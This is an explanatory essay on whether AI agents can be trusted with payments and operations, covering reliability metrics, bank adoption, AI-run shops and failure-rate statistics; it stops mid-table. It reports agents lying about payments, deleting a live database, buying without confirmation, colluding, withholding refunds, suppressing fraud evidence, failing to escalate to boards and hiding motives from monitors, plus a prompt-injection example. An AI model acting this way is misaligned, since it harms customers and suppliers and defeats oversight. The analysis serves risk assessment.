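# Whether AI Agents Can Be Trusted With Money and Operations, and What Reliability Standards That Would Take

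## What it means to give an AI agent control of money or operations

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a bank account, an email inbox or a computer terminal, so that it can choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A language model alone only produces text, so it can answer a question about an unpaid bill but can't pay it. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it instructions and a memory of earlier steps, runs the commands it writes, and returns the results so that it can choose its next step.

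Some companies now let agents pay bills, place orders, hire staff and change live computer systems without a person approving each step. Financial authority is permission to commit money or property without such approval. Control of operations is permission to run a business or its computers in the same way, for example by ordering stock, restarting servers or changing who has access to a database.

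Whether such authority is safe depends on both the model and how it is deployed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose first author was formerly acting head of the US national bank regulator, assesses the deployment, meaning one particular agent as installed, with its model version, scaffold, tools, permissions and setting. An agent that can only read data in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product holding live bank credentials. An agent that was safely confined may also stop being so when a vendor updates the model or an engineer adds a tool, even if nobody decided to give it more power.

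### One supplier payment, from invoice to settled transfer

Suppose a furniture maker receives an emailed invoice for $18,400 from its timber supplier. Paying it takes several steps, and an agent could do nearly all of them alone.

1. **Reading.** Someone copies the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank details into the accounting system. An agent can do this from the email. A wrong digit costs little if somebody catches it before payment.
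2. **Matching.** Someone compares the invoice with the original order and with the warehouse's record of what arrived. If the order said $18,150, an agent could accept the difference or write to the supplier to dispute it.
3. **Checking the payee.** Someone compares the bank details on the invoice with those on file. A mismatch may mean that the supplier has changed banks, or that a thief has forged the invoice. An agent able to edit supplier records could overwrite the stored details, and every later payment would then go to the new account.
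4. **Approving.** A manager accepts that the company owes the money. An agent could stand in for the manager.
5. **Releasing.** Someone enters the transfer at the bank and releases it. Many companies split this between two people, so that no single employee can send money alone. An agent with both sets of credentials removes that protection.
6. **Settling.** The banks complete the transfer. The agent has nothing left to decide, and the money now belongs to whoever holds the receiving account.
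7. **Recording.** Someone marks the invoice as paid and checks the books against the bank statement. If the agent that made the payment also does this, it is checking its own work.

### Which actions a company can take back

Before the payment goes out, the furniture maker can correct nearly any mistake with some staff time. Afterwards it must rely on others, such as the receiving bank, to return the money, and a thief will usually have moved it by then. An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo with modest effort or expense, such as a completed wire transfer.

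Hsu and colleagues grade agents' actions largely by how easily they can be reversed. They class a draft as fully reversible, a blocked card or a trade still inside its cancellation window as partly reversible, and a message to a customer as hard to reverse. They class moving funds and changing access permissions or live systems as irreversible. Changes to permissions and live systems also carry the danger that an agent may expand its own powers. Reversibility depends on circumstances too. A company with a good backup can restore a deleted database in an afternoon, while a small company without one may go out of business.

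A less independent agent can be more dangerous than a fully autonomous one. Judging only by the actions each agent can take, Hsu and colleagues rate an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval as a higher risk than a fully autonomous agent that can only read data. They add that access to sensitive data can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably.

### From advice to running a business

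An agent can have different levels of authority, and the timber invoice illustrates most of them. At the lowest level, the agent advises. It reports that the invoice matches the order and is due on Friday, and a clerk does the rest. At the next level, the agent drafts, filling in the payment form for the clerk to check and submit. An agent that acts after approval uses the bank's system itself, but waits for a person to agree to each payment.

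Letting the agent act within a cap is a larger change. The company might let it pay known suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $50,000 a month without asking. A person would still handle the $18,400 invoice, but not most of the others. The cap is a hard limit if software outside the model enforces it and the agent cannot change it, whereas an instruction to stay under $5,000 does not guarantee that the agent will. In the most extreme case, an agent runs a whole business. It chooses suppliers, sets prices, hires staff and decides which bills to pay first, while the owner sets a goal and looks at the results.

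Financial authority, as defined above, begins at the cap. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in agent payments, draw their line in the same place. Their "autonomous financial agent" runs on one or more language models, holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions itself, deals with outside systems, and needs no human approval for each transaction. The definition leaves out chatbots that only advise, "co-pilot" tools that wait for confirmation, and trading programs that follow fixed rules. (Researchers and standards bodies have also proposed more formal scales of autonomy.)

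Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, asks instead whether software can create or discharge an obligation. A simple script with access to a wallet may meet this test, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot commit its owner to anything does not. The test can also include agents without bank access. If the furniture maker's agent has only an email account and writes to the supplier accepting a 10 per cent price rise, it may have committed the company to thousands of dollars.

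### Four ways for an agent to fall short

Whether an agent is good enough to handle money depends on at least four qualities, and an agent can have any three of them without the fourth.

Capability is what an agent can do on a good attempt, usually reported as an average success rate over a set of tasks. Suppose the timber supplier sends invoices in euros, less a credit for damaged boards, and the agent cannot work out the amount due. Each time, it stops and passes the invoice to a clerk. The agent lacks a skill, but it fails predictably and doesn't hide the failure, so the company loses only some of the clerk's time.

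Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs under stated conditions, and how limited the harm is when it fails. A second agent handles euros and credits easily. One afternoon the bank's website times out just after the agent has released the $18,400. The agent takes the missing confirmation for a failed payment and sends the money again, though it had handled the same fault correctly on other days. Even if this agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the furniture maker can learn very little from that rate about how much money it would lose in the remaining one per cent.

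Good conduct means avoiding deceptive, unlawful or unauthorised behaviour; an honest mistake is not misconduct. A third agent, told to keep the company's cash balance high, tells the supplier that the payment went out on Monday when it did not. The agent has made no arithmetic error and no outsider has interfered with it. It has told a lie that helps it towards its goal, and it might do so every month. Making the agent more skilled would not prevent this, and could make the lie harder to catch.

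Resistance to manipulation is the ability to keep to the owner's instructions when somebody else tries to change them. Suppose a fourth agent is skilled, consistent and truthful. A thief sends it a copy of the timber invoice with an instruction hidden in white text on a white background to update the supplier's bank details before paying. The agent follows the instruction and pays the thief. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions.

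Some writers use the word "reliability" more broadly than others. Hsu and colleagues use it to mean assurance that an agent will stay within intended bounds, which covers some of what the third and fourth examples describe. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing evidence, because a company can learn a good deal about the first two agents from a test on ordinary invoices, but almost nothing about the fourth.

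### What a language model adds to older automation

Software has handled money without human approval of each transaction for decades. When a shopper taps a card, a fraud-detection program approves or declines the purchase within milliseconds, too fast for a bank employee to review the decision. Hsu and colleagues cite this as an example of a system that acts without approval at the time, but only within rules set in advance. Trading programs likewise send orders to exchanges according to fixed rules. Mao and colleagues therefore see the novelty of agent payments in the combination of automatic payment with open-ended reasoning, tools that may not be trustworthy, and attacks written in ordinary language.

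A card-fraud program has very few possible outputs, and its worst single mistake is to decline an honest customer's purchase or approve a fraudulent one. An AI agent with an inbox, a bank login and write access to supplier records can combine them in ways nobody listed beforehand. The fraud program reads fields such as the amount and the merchant's location, but the agent also reads prose, which may contain facts and commands in the same sentence. And because language models generate text partly by chance, the same agent may treat the same invoice differently on two occasions.

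Agents are also harder to test. A bank can run a new fraud program over last year's purchases and count the errors, because it now knows which purchases were fraudulent. Old records are less useful for testing an agent, because its actions affect what happens next. A supplier's reply, for example, depends on the email the agent sent. According to Gong, a trading algorithm usually sits inside one institution and serves one strategy, under that firm's own risk controls, while an agent may buy data from one service, order an analysis from another and pay a third to carry out a trade, so its owner relies on a chain of suppliers.

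Older automation can be unsafe too, and agents can still be a good choice. Companies want to hand over work that fixed rules cannot handle, such as reading an invoice in an unfamiliar layout or a supplier's long, rambling explanation of a problem. Most of an agent's value comes from its freedom to handle such cases, though that freedom also makes it hard to test.

### How far banks and payment firms have gone

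By late 2026 agents were common inside large financial firms, mostly at the lower steps of authority. Employees of the Swiss bank UBS were using more than 12,700 personal AI agents, a figure the bank gave with its third-quarter results, according to PYMNTS's *UBS Employees Run 12,700 AI Agents as Bank Automation Accelerates* (2026). Hsu and colleagues collect similar figures from other firms:

| Firm | Reported use of agents |
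|---|---|
| BNY, a US custody bank | 20,000 employees building agents on an internal platform with more than 125 live AI uses |
| DBS, a Singaporean bank | Agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees |
| Stripe, a payments company | More than 1,300 agent-written code changes accepted each week, after human review |

These numbers come from the firms or their suppliers, and they measure activity rather than how much control agents have. A bank could have 20,000 people building agents without letting any of those agents send money. Where the reports describe the work, a person usually handles the last step. At BNY, for example, an agent can read a client's query about an unsettled transfer, pull the records and draft a reply, which a manager reviews before it goes out. Even though the agent only drafts in this task, BNY's open payment investigations have fallen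 by nearly 80 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026).

Financial firms were using AI to partly automate decisions before the current agents. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75 per cent of UK financial firms already used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous.

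Agents that make purchases are at an earlier stage. Visa (2025) announced in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed "hundreds" of agent-initiated transactions. By the following October, the company had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Hobart-Williams (2026) reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that AI-driven commerce was still low, though Visa saw promise in payments between businesses.

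Banks have been even stricter with outside agents that customers bring themselves. In one week of October 2026, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said that these agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse, a personal assistant that Meta had launched the month before, dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorised services read balances. In Germany, Scalable Capital went further and let customers place trades through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hong (2026) reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* that the customer had to approve each trade and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

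JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, cited the risk of "rogue agents" to justify blocking outside agents, but banks also have a commercial reason to keep them out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to wherever it earns the most. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3 per cent on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The restrictions are therefore weak evidence about how well the agents work. Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, though it had seen no unauthorised or rogue ones, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026).

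Liability is one concern when AI agents handle money. Some customers have given an agent their login and password. Banks typically flag and block the transactions that follow, but according to Dunya News, they cannot count as unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and is limiting agents' access while it works out with their developers who pays when a payment goes wrong.

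## The main positions on trusting agents with money

Banks and payment firms have mostly kept agents at the lower levels of authority, and people who study agents disagree about how long that caution should last. Some researchers argue that agents are more skilled than they are reliable, so businesses shouldn't leave them unattended yet. Others think there is no general answer to whether agents can be trusted, and that a company can only establish whether one deployment is fit for one job. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that builds and tests agents, wants to let them run real businesses now, under close monitoring, because it expects their weaknesses to stay hidden otherwise. Some researchers worry less about agents making mistakes than about agents cheating when told to make a profit.

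### Waiting until reliability catches up with skill

The fullest case for waiting comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026). They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They propose ways to measure reliability and do not call for a ban on unattended agents, but their reasoning gives a company good grounds for waiting.

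They start with a weakness of average success rates, which don't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose the furniture maker tries two agents that each handle 90 per cent of invoices correctly. One fails on every invoice in a foreign currency and on nothing else, so the company can send those invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. The other fails on one invoice in ten at random, so the clerk would have to check them all.

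One of the consistency measures Rabanser and colleagues propose distinguishes these two agents. A tester runs each task many times, records its success rate p, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the results over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on any task where it always succeeds or always fails, so the agent that struggles only with foreign currency scores 1 overall. The agent with random failures has a p of 0.9 on every invoice and scores about 0.64. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

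A 90 per cent success rate may be good enough for an assistant. If the furniture maker receives 200 invoices a month and a clerk reviews the agent's drafts, the clerk spends some time correcting 20 bad ones. If nobody reviews the drafts, the same agent makes up to 20 bad payments a month, and the company may never recover some of the money.

The size of the errors also matters. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare but catastrophic harm. They take this approach from industries where failures kill people. The US aviation regulator, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Paying invoices hardly requires that standard, but a company that leaves an agent unattended should know roughly how bad the agent's worst failures could be.

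The Princeton group also cites two failures outside the laboratory. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The group writes that internal assessments had judged both agents capable. Two incidents are not enough to estimate how often such failures happen.

This case for waiting has two gaps. It does not establish how reliable an agent must be, given that human clerks also pay the wrong invoices. It also covers only ordinary faults and variations, because Rabanser and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks and whether an agent has acceptable values. An agent with excellent scores could still follow a thief's hidden instruction or lie to a supplier.

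### Trusting an agent with a stated job

Hsu and colleagues, who include Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School and Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh, think the question "Is this agent reliable?" is incomplete because the answer depends on four conditions: the agent's independence, its setting, its permitted actions and the controls around it. They borrow the idea from automated driving, where the safe level of automation depends on the operating conditions. Because agents can take a far wider range of actions than a car, Hsu and colleagues want a company to set all four conditions before claiming anything about reliability.

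The furniture maker might then claim that its agent can safely pay invoices of up to $5,000 without approval, in dollars, to suppliers already on file, when the order and the warehouse record match. The agent may not edit supplier records, and the bank's software enforces the cap. Hsu and colleagues value such a claim because each part of it can turn out to be false:

- If the agent goes ahead and pays an invoice in euros, it has left the setting that the claim covers.
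- If the agent's login would let it change a supplier's bank details, the claim fails even if the agent has never done so.
- If the cap appears in the company's policy manual but not in the bank's settings, the claim fails again.
- If a different deployment depends on a clerk's approval, and the logs show that the clerk approves everything by reflex, that disproves the claim that a person is in control.

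A company can use this approach without waiting for agents to become reliable at everything. But Hsu and colleagues would refuse to vouch for an agent that failed a minimum safety requirement, however good its average performance, and a new model or tool could void an earlier claim. They propose recording each claim and its evidence in a standard document, the Agent Reliability Profile. They argue that delay is also harmful because, without a common way to describe agents, banks adopt them more slowly than their abilities warrant, and a serious accident could push regulators into crude rules.

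Some companies already sell agents with narrow limits. Aion, a finance platform for growing businesses, launched an agent in November 2026 that pays bills, chases unpaid invoices and prepares the monthly accounts. A person with approval rights must sign in to approve each payment, and typing "yes" in a chat does not count, according to AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026), a guide for small businesses. Aion's agent therefore has no financial authority in the sense used here. Its launch suggests companies want help paying bills, but it is not evidence that an agent could safely pay them alone.

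Boundaries are harder to draw around more general systems. Stripe's internal platform connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and its teams create and change agents continuously. Hsu and colleagues accept that one claim about such a platform as a whole would be too broad to mean much. They would instead have the platform's software limit what any agent built there can do. They add that such a limit would not show whether an agent's work is good. The furniture maker's agent could stay within its monthly cap of $50,000 and still spend all of it on unneeded timber.

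### Letting agents run real businesses under watch

In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform behind its own AI-run businesses, to outsiders who join a waiting list. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Pion gives agents email, a phone, a web browser and banking, and the company describes it as an "agent designed to run any company fully autonomously". Andon Labs said it opened Pion for research, because it wanted more experiments, in more kinds of business, than it could run itself.

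Andon Labs explained its reasoning in an essay, *Why we built Pion*, which technews (2026) summarised in Japanese in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*. For about two years, the company had been asking when AI systems would be able to acquire real-world resources on their own. It began with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. In late 2024, models could barely string several actions together. One of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, tried to contact the FBI after concluding that criminals had hacked its bank account. By May 2025, a newer model had beaten the human baseline, and later models kept breaking the record.

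When models improve this quickly, a judgement about them soon goes out of date. Andon Labs called its agents "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves" in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Less than a year later, its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't "actually think humans can do much better" at running the vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. His remark suggests that a company should repeat its tests often instead of relying on last year's judgement. It does not justify giving an agent a larger company to run, because a vending machine is a very simple business and Petersson has an interest in its success.

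Andon Labs argues for using real businesses because simulations leave out too much. A real shop runs out of stock, payments fail, and customers haggle or make strange requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hosted the vending machine for a similar reason. It wanted to see how the simulated results carried over to the physical world, and it considered a small office shop a good preliminary test of whether an AI could manage money and stock.

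The company also believes that AI-run businesses are coming whatever it does. In a statement about its San Francisco shop, quoted by blooloop, it said it would "rather be the ones running it first". It doubts that people can go on checking what agents do, and in its profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator it calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". If that is right, software will have to do most of the monitoring, and the people who develop that software will need real agents to practise on.

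According to technews, Andon Labs' essay accepts that large numbers of neglected AI businesses could cause more accidents, and that an AI with its own goals could earn money and spend it on pursuing them. The company therefore says that strong automated monitoring has to come first. At the San Francisco shop, it employs the staff itself and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. But it told blooloop that such guarantees would become unworkable as its work continued.

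These concessions make the timing of Pion's release hard to defend. Andon Labs has opened the platform while still arguing for the monitoring that it says must come first, although the waiting list lets it control the pace. Technews objects that the planned safeguards remain abstract and that people other than researchers will use the tool. The businesses have mostly done badly so far. Andon Labs' shop and café were losing money in September, and so were all 15 online businesses listed in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which models invent and run their own companies. Experiments that lose money can still be worthwhile, because a failed shop can teach as much as a successful one, but only if somebody records what went wrong. A business owner using Pion has less reason to do that than Andon Labs has.

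### The danger of a skilled agent that cheats

Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, and Harper Jung, a doctoral student there, asked agents to run a simulated vending machine business for a year and maximise its profits. They neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbade it. Some agents withheld refunds or colluded on prices, and Soltes told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that they had done so deliberately to increase profits.

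If Soltes is right, more skill will not solve the problem. A more skilled agent makes fewer arithmetic errors because they get in the way of its goal. But keeping a customer's refund helps an agent reach a profit goal, so an agent that gets better at finding ways to make money may also get better at finding dishonest ones. An agent can act "deliberately" without having human motives. The behaviour matters to a company because it follows from the goal the company set and is therefore likely to recur.

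A later result fits this worry. Claude Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing bids from suppliers, breaking truces with competitors and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Although one model's result cannot establish that skill leads to cheating, it does show that a company choosing an agent by its profits could end up with a dishonest one.

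Cheating may not require an extreme instruction. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) gave eight models ambiguous signs of a safety problem. Each model judged the same scenario with and without a profit goal, which warned equally against raising needless alarms and missing serious risks. The goal still reduced how often models took the matter to the company's board by 13.9 percentage points. An equally forceful safety goal produced no comparable shift, so the paper attributes the effect to the goal's direction and not merely to its presence. This matters for human oversight, because directors cannot act on a problem that their agent does not report to them.

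An agent's misconduct may harm people other than the company that owns it. Rivasseau (2026) notes that research on AI scheming has focused on risks to the companies that use AI. He studied agents that protect a company at other people's expense. In most runs of his staged scenario, agents told to maximise profit chose to suppress evidence of fraud. An owner who benefits from such behaviour has little reason to look for it, so a company's satisfaction with its agent is poor evidence that the agent behaves well.

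Adding more agents to keep each other honest may not help either. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) describes experiments such as a simulated consultancy, where specialised agents email one another and produce a business proposal together. The groups did better work than single agents but were less aligned.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and TechRepublic cautions that Claude Opus 5 might not behave the same way in a live business. The Harvard agents also had no explicit rule against misconduct. Telling them to pay every refund and never fix prices might have prevented much of it, though owners can only forbid misconduct they anticipate.

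Andon Labs, the most prominent advocate of real-world trials, has also supplied much of the evidence for this worry. It built Vending-Bench as part of a set of tests for dangerous abilities, to find out whether an AI could gather money and other resources on its own. In its August 2025 report, it acknowledged that agents might learn to keep their real motives out of any output that people monitor. Technews notes that behaviour such as collusion and deception becomes harder to detect as models grow more capable. So the rapid progress that makes new trials worthwhile could also make their results harder to trust.

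### How far the positions are compatible

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton and Hsu and colleagues disagree less than they might seem to. Both groups borrow from safety engineering, and neither accepts good average performance as an excuse for a serious safety failure. Rabanser and colleagues write that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits, which is close to the argument for trusting an agent with a defined job. A company could accept both arguments by letting an agent pay small, routine bills without giving it general control of the company's money.

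The furniture maker could go further and combine ideas from each position. It might give the agent a few hundred dollars to spend in a real trial, since tests on old invoices will miss some problems. It could tell the agent to pay correct invoices on time rather than to keep the cash balance high. Someone other than the agent could read suppliers' complaints.

Some differences would remain. An agent that can run "any company" has no stated boundary, so Hsu and colleagues would have nothing to test. Aion's product depends on human approval, which Andon Labs does not expect to last. An agent can also be dishonest while staying within its boundary. The furniture maker's agent could lie to a supplier about a payment without exceeding its spending limits.

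### The questions that divide them

1. **How low must the failure rate be, and how much testing would show it?** Those who would wait want evidence about rare disasters as well as average success. A narrow job with small payments may need much less evidence than control of a whole company.
2. **Do agents become more reliable as they become more capable?** Andon Labs expects better models to overcome many of today's failures. The Princeton group found that reliability had improved much more slowly than skill.
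3. **What have AI-run businesses shown?** Petersson sees rapid progress at the vending machine, while critics see a shop that loses money and leans on its human staff. They also disagree about how much anyone can learn from a handful of small businesses.
4. **Do agents stay honest when their goal is profit?** If cheating comes mainly from careless instructions, owners can do much to prevent it. If it comes with skill at making money, better models could make it worse.
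5. **How well do agents do the work that companies want to hand over?** Success with a vending machine says little about bookkeeping or repairing a live computer system, and an agent might be ready for one of these jobs long before the other.
6. **Can hard limits contain mistakes and fraud?** The case for trusting an agent with a stated job depends heavily on software that the agent cannot override. Limits on payments may do little about lies, or about losses that build up through many permitted transactions.
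7. **Does human approval work?** Aion relies on it for every payment, Andon Labs calls it a mirage, and Hsu and colleagues would accept it only where the records show that people really do review what they approve.
8. **Who should certify an agent, and against what standard?** A company can test its own deployment most easily, but it may also profit from the agent's misconduct. Outside assessors would be more independent, and they would need a common standard and access to the live system.

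## How low a failure rate must be, and how much testing would show it

Clerks make mistakes when they pay a company's bills, so an agent doing the same job can make them too, as long as they cost less than the agent saves. For ordinary mistakes, the company can use its own figures to work out the highest failure rate it can accept, and a fairly short trial can show whether an agent stays within that limit. Rare disasters are much harder to deal with, because a single one can wipe out years of savings and might not appear even in a long trial.

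### Working out the bar from costs

Suppose a wholesaler pays 10,000 invoices a month and is thinking of giving the job to an agent. If a payment goes wrong with probability p, and a bad payment costs L on average, then mistakes cost the company p × L per payment over the long run. This is the expected loss. If the agent also saves an amount s in running costs on each payment, delegation pays when that saving is larger than the added expected loss:

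s > (p_agent × L_agent) − (p_human × L_human)

Suppose the agent saves $2 a payment, and a bad payment costs $400 on average whether the agent or a clerk makes it. The agent's error rate can then be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than a clerk's before the errors cancel the savings, because $2 divided by $400 is 0.005. If clerks get 1 per cent of payments wrong, the agent can get up to 1.5 per cent wrong. At that limit, on 10,000 payments a month, the agent makes 50 more bad payments than clerks would, and these cost the $20,000 it saves.

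The acceptable failure rate therefore depends on how well people do the job now. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail quite often at some operations, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients.

The acceptable error rate also falls if the agent's mistakes cost more than a clerk's. A clerk who misreads a supplier's new invoice layout may notice the next day, while an agent may repeat the error all month. If that doubles the agent's average loss per mistake to $800, its error rate has to stay below 0.75 per cent, which is lower than the clerks' own rate. The rule covers only the costs a company chooses to count, so a wholesaler that ignores the harm to a supplier it pays late will accept too many errors.

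### How one rare loss can reverse the answer

Now suppose that once in every 100,000 payments the agent sends $1 million to the wrong account, and that clerks never do this. This error adds $10 to the expected loss on each payment, five times the saving. Using the agent would then lose money even if it were otherwise as accurate as the clerks. Even if it made no ordinary mistakes, it would be worth using only if the clerks got more than 2 per cent of payments wrong.

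This is a tail loss, a rare loss large enough to outweigh many ordinary successes. The wholesaler would probably not discover it in a short trial. At 10,000 payments a month, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the million-dollar error in its first month, in which case the manager would see only the $20,000 in savings. Over a year, the chance of at least one such error is about 70 per cent.

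Expected loss can also make a rare, large loss look more tolerable than it is. If a $1 million error happened only once in a million payments, it would add just $1 to the expected cost of each payment, and the agent would pay for itself on average. But a single such error would bankrupt a wholesaler with $500,000 in the bank, so the wholesaler needs a separate limit on the most it could lose at once.

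Rabanser and colleagues propose a safety score that is calculated by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Their severity scale runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, so a serious violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, while the wholesaler's worst error costs 2,500 times as much as an ordinary bad payment. A company deciding what to delegate should therefore measure the severity of errors in dollars, though the scale may be adequate for comparing models.

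### Errors over a long job

Many jobs take dozens of steps, and a small chance of error at each step adds up. If each step fails independently with probability p, an agent completes n steps without error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula to work out how likely flight software is to fail during a flight. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 50 steps without error with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. To complete the whole job 99 per cent of the time, it would have to get about 99.98 per cent of steps right, or make about one error in 5,000 steps.

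An agent can often correct an error before it ruins the job, which the formula doesn't account for. For example, an agent that misreads an invoice may notice when the total doesn't match the order. If the agent catches and repairs 90 per cent of its errors in time, its effective error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent a step, and it completes about 95 per cent of 50-step jobs. To complete 99 per cent, it would have to repair about 98 per cent of its errors.

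Recovery works only while a mistake can still be reversed, so it does little for a transfer that has already settled. Trying to recover can also cause harm, as when the agent paid the timber supplier twice.

The formula also fails when errors are not spread evenly. If most of them fall on a few difficult invoices, several errors may spoil one job and leave the others untouched, so the agent will complete more jobs than the formula predicts. But one wrong entry in the agent's memory could affect every later job. A company will learn more from counting how many whole jobs succeed than from multiplying the success rates of single steps.

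### The rule of three

A company that tests an agent and sees no failures can work out how high the failure rate could still plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials all succeeding is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n, and lower when p is higher. So n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

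The table applies the rule to the wholesaler and to the furniture maker, which pays only 200 invoices a month. The last row shows the failure rate at which the million-dollar error would cost $2 a payment on average and cancel the whole saving.

| Failure rate to rule out | Payments needed without a failure | Time at 10,000 a month | Time at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 600 | 2 days | 3 months |
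| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 years | 125 years |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million | 12.5 years | 625 years |

Either company could test for ordinary errors fairly quickly, but it couldn't rule out the million-dollar error by watching its own payments. After a month without one, the wholesaler could conclude only that the error happens in fewer than three of every 10,000 payments, which would still allow an expected loss of up to $300 per payment.

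At 99 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.6/n instead of 3/n (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*), so a company must run about half as many trials again to support the same rate. It also needs more trials if any of them fail. With one failure, the wholesaler would need about 950 payments, not 600, to support a rate below 0.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

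Requiring 600 payments without an error is a stricter test than the wholesaler needs, because its limit was 0.5 percentage points above the clerks' error rate. If the clerks get 1 per cent of payments wrong, an equally good agent would probably make about six errors in 600 and fail the test. A fair comparison would take roughly 5,000 payments by the agent and 5,000 by the clerks to have a good chance of showing that the gap is within 0.5 points.

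An agent can also pass a test at 95 per cent confidence by luck. If the wholesaler tried 20 agents that each failed 0.5 per cent of the time, at least one would probably complete 600 payments without an error, and the wholesaler might well choose that one.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 10,000 payments without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 without one would be 50%.

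### Why a real trial shows less than the formula suggests

The rule of three holds only if the failure rate stays constant, the trials are independent, the tester notices every failure, and the software will meet the same mix of inputs in future. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar mix is not enough. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never appeared in the old records but occasionally occurs in a new job, the software will fail there despite its excellent history.

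Similarly, testing an email-reading agent on 300,000 honest invoices provides almost no evidence of how it would respond to a thief who plants instructions in one, because the thief picks the input most likely to make the agent fail. Ordinary changes can also make earlier trials unrepresentative of the agent's job, such as when the wholesaler takes on foreign suppliers or its bank redesigns the payment page.

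**Model updates** can invalidate all the earlier evidence. The wholesaler needs two and a half years to observe 300,000 payments, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model several times by then. Even an update that corrects a known fault can add a new one. Littlewood and Strigini write that a bad fix could make software worse by any amount, and that running the new version for a long time is the only way to be confident in it.

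A vendor's good record with earlier updates gives a company only limited assurance about the next one. Under a formula in the same paper, someone who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n attempts should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good updates in a row, the next has a 90 per cent chance of going well, which is far too low if a bad update could cost $1 million.

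Correlated errors make a trial less informative than its size suggests. If 600 test invoices come from 12 suppliers, and the agent reads each supplier's layout either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, the company has tested closer to 12 independent cases than 600.

Correlated errors also make it less useful to have a second agent check the first. If two agents each missed 1 per cent of bad invoices independently, both would miss only one in 10,000. But if the same confusing invoices fool them both, they could miss as many as one in 100. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version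 fails, another is more likely to fail too. Two agents built on the same model probably share even more weaknesses than programs written by different people.

Failures can go undetected, because a supplier may not complain about a missing payment for weeks and a company that has been overpaid may never mention it. The wholesaler should wait for suppliers' statements before it counts a month as free of failures.

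### The bars that other industries set

Engineers in some industries already work with strict numerical targets. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has two targets, depending on how often the plant calls on the safety system. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, gives the bands:

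| Level | Called on at most once a year: chance of failing when called | Called on more often, or continuously: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
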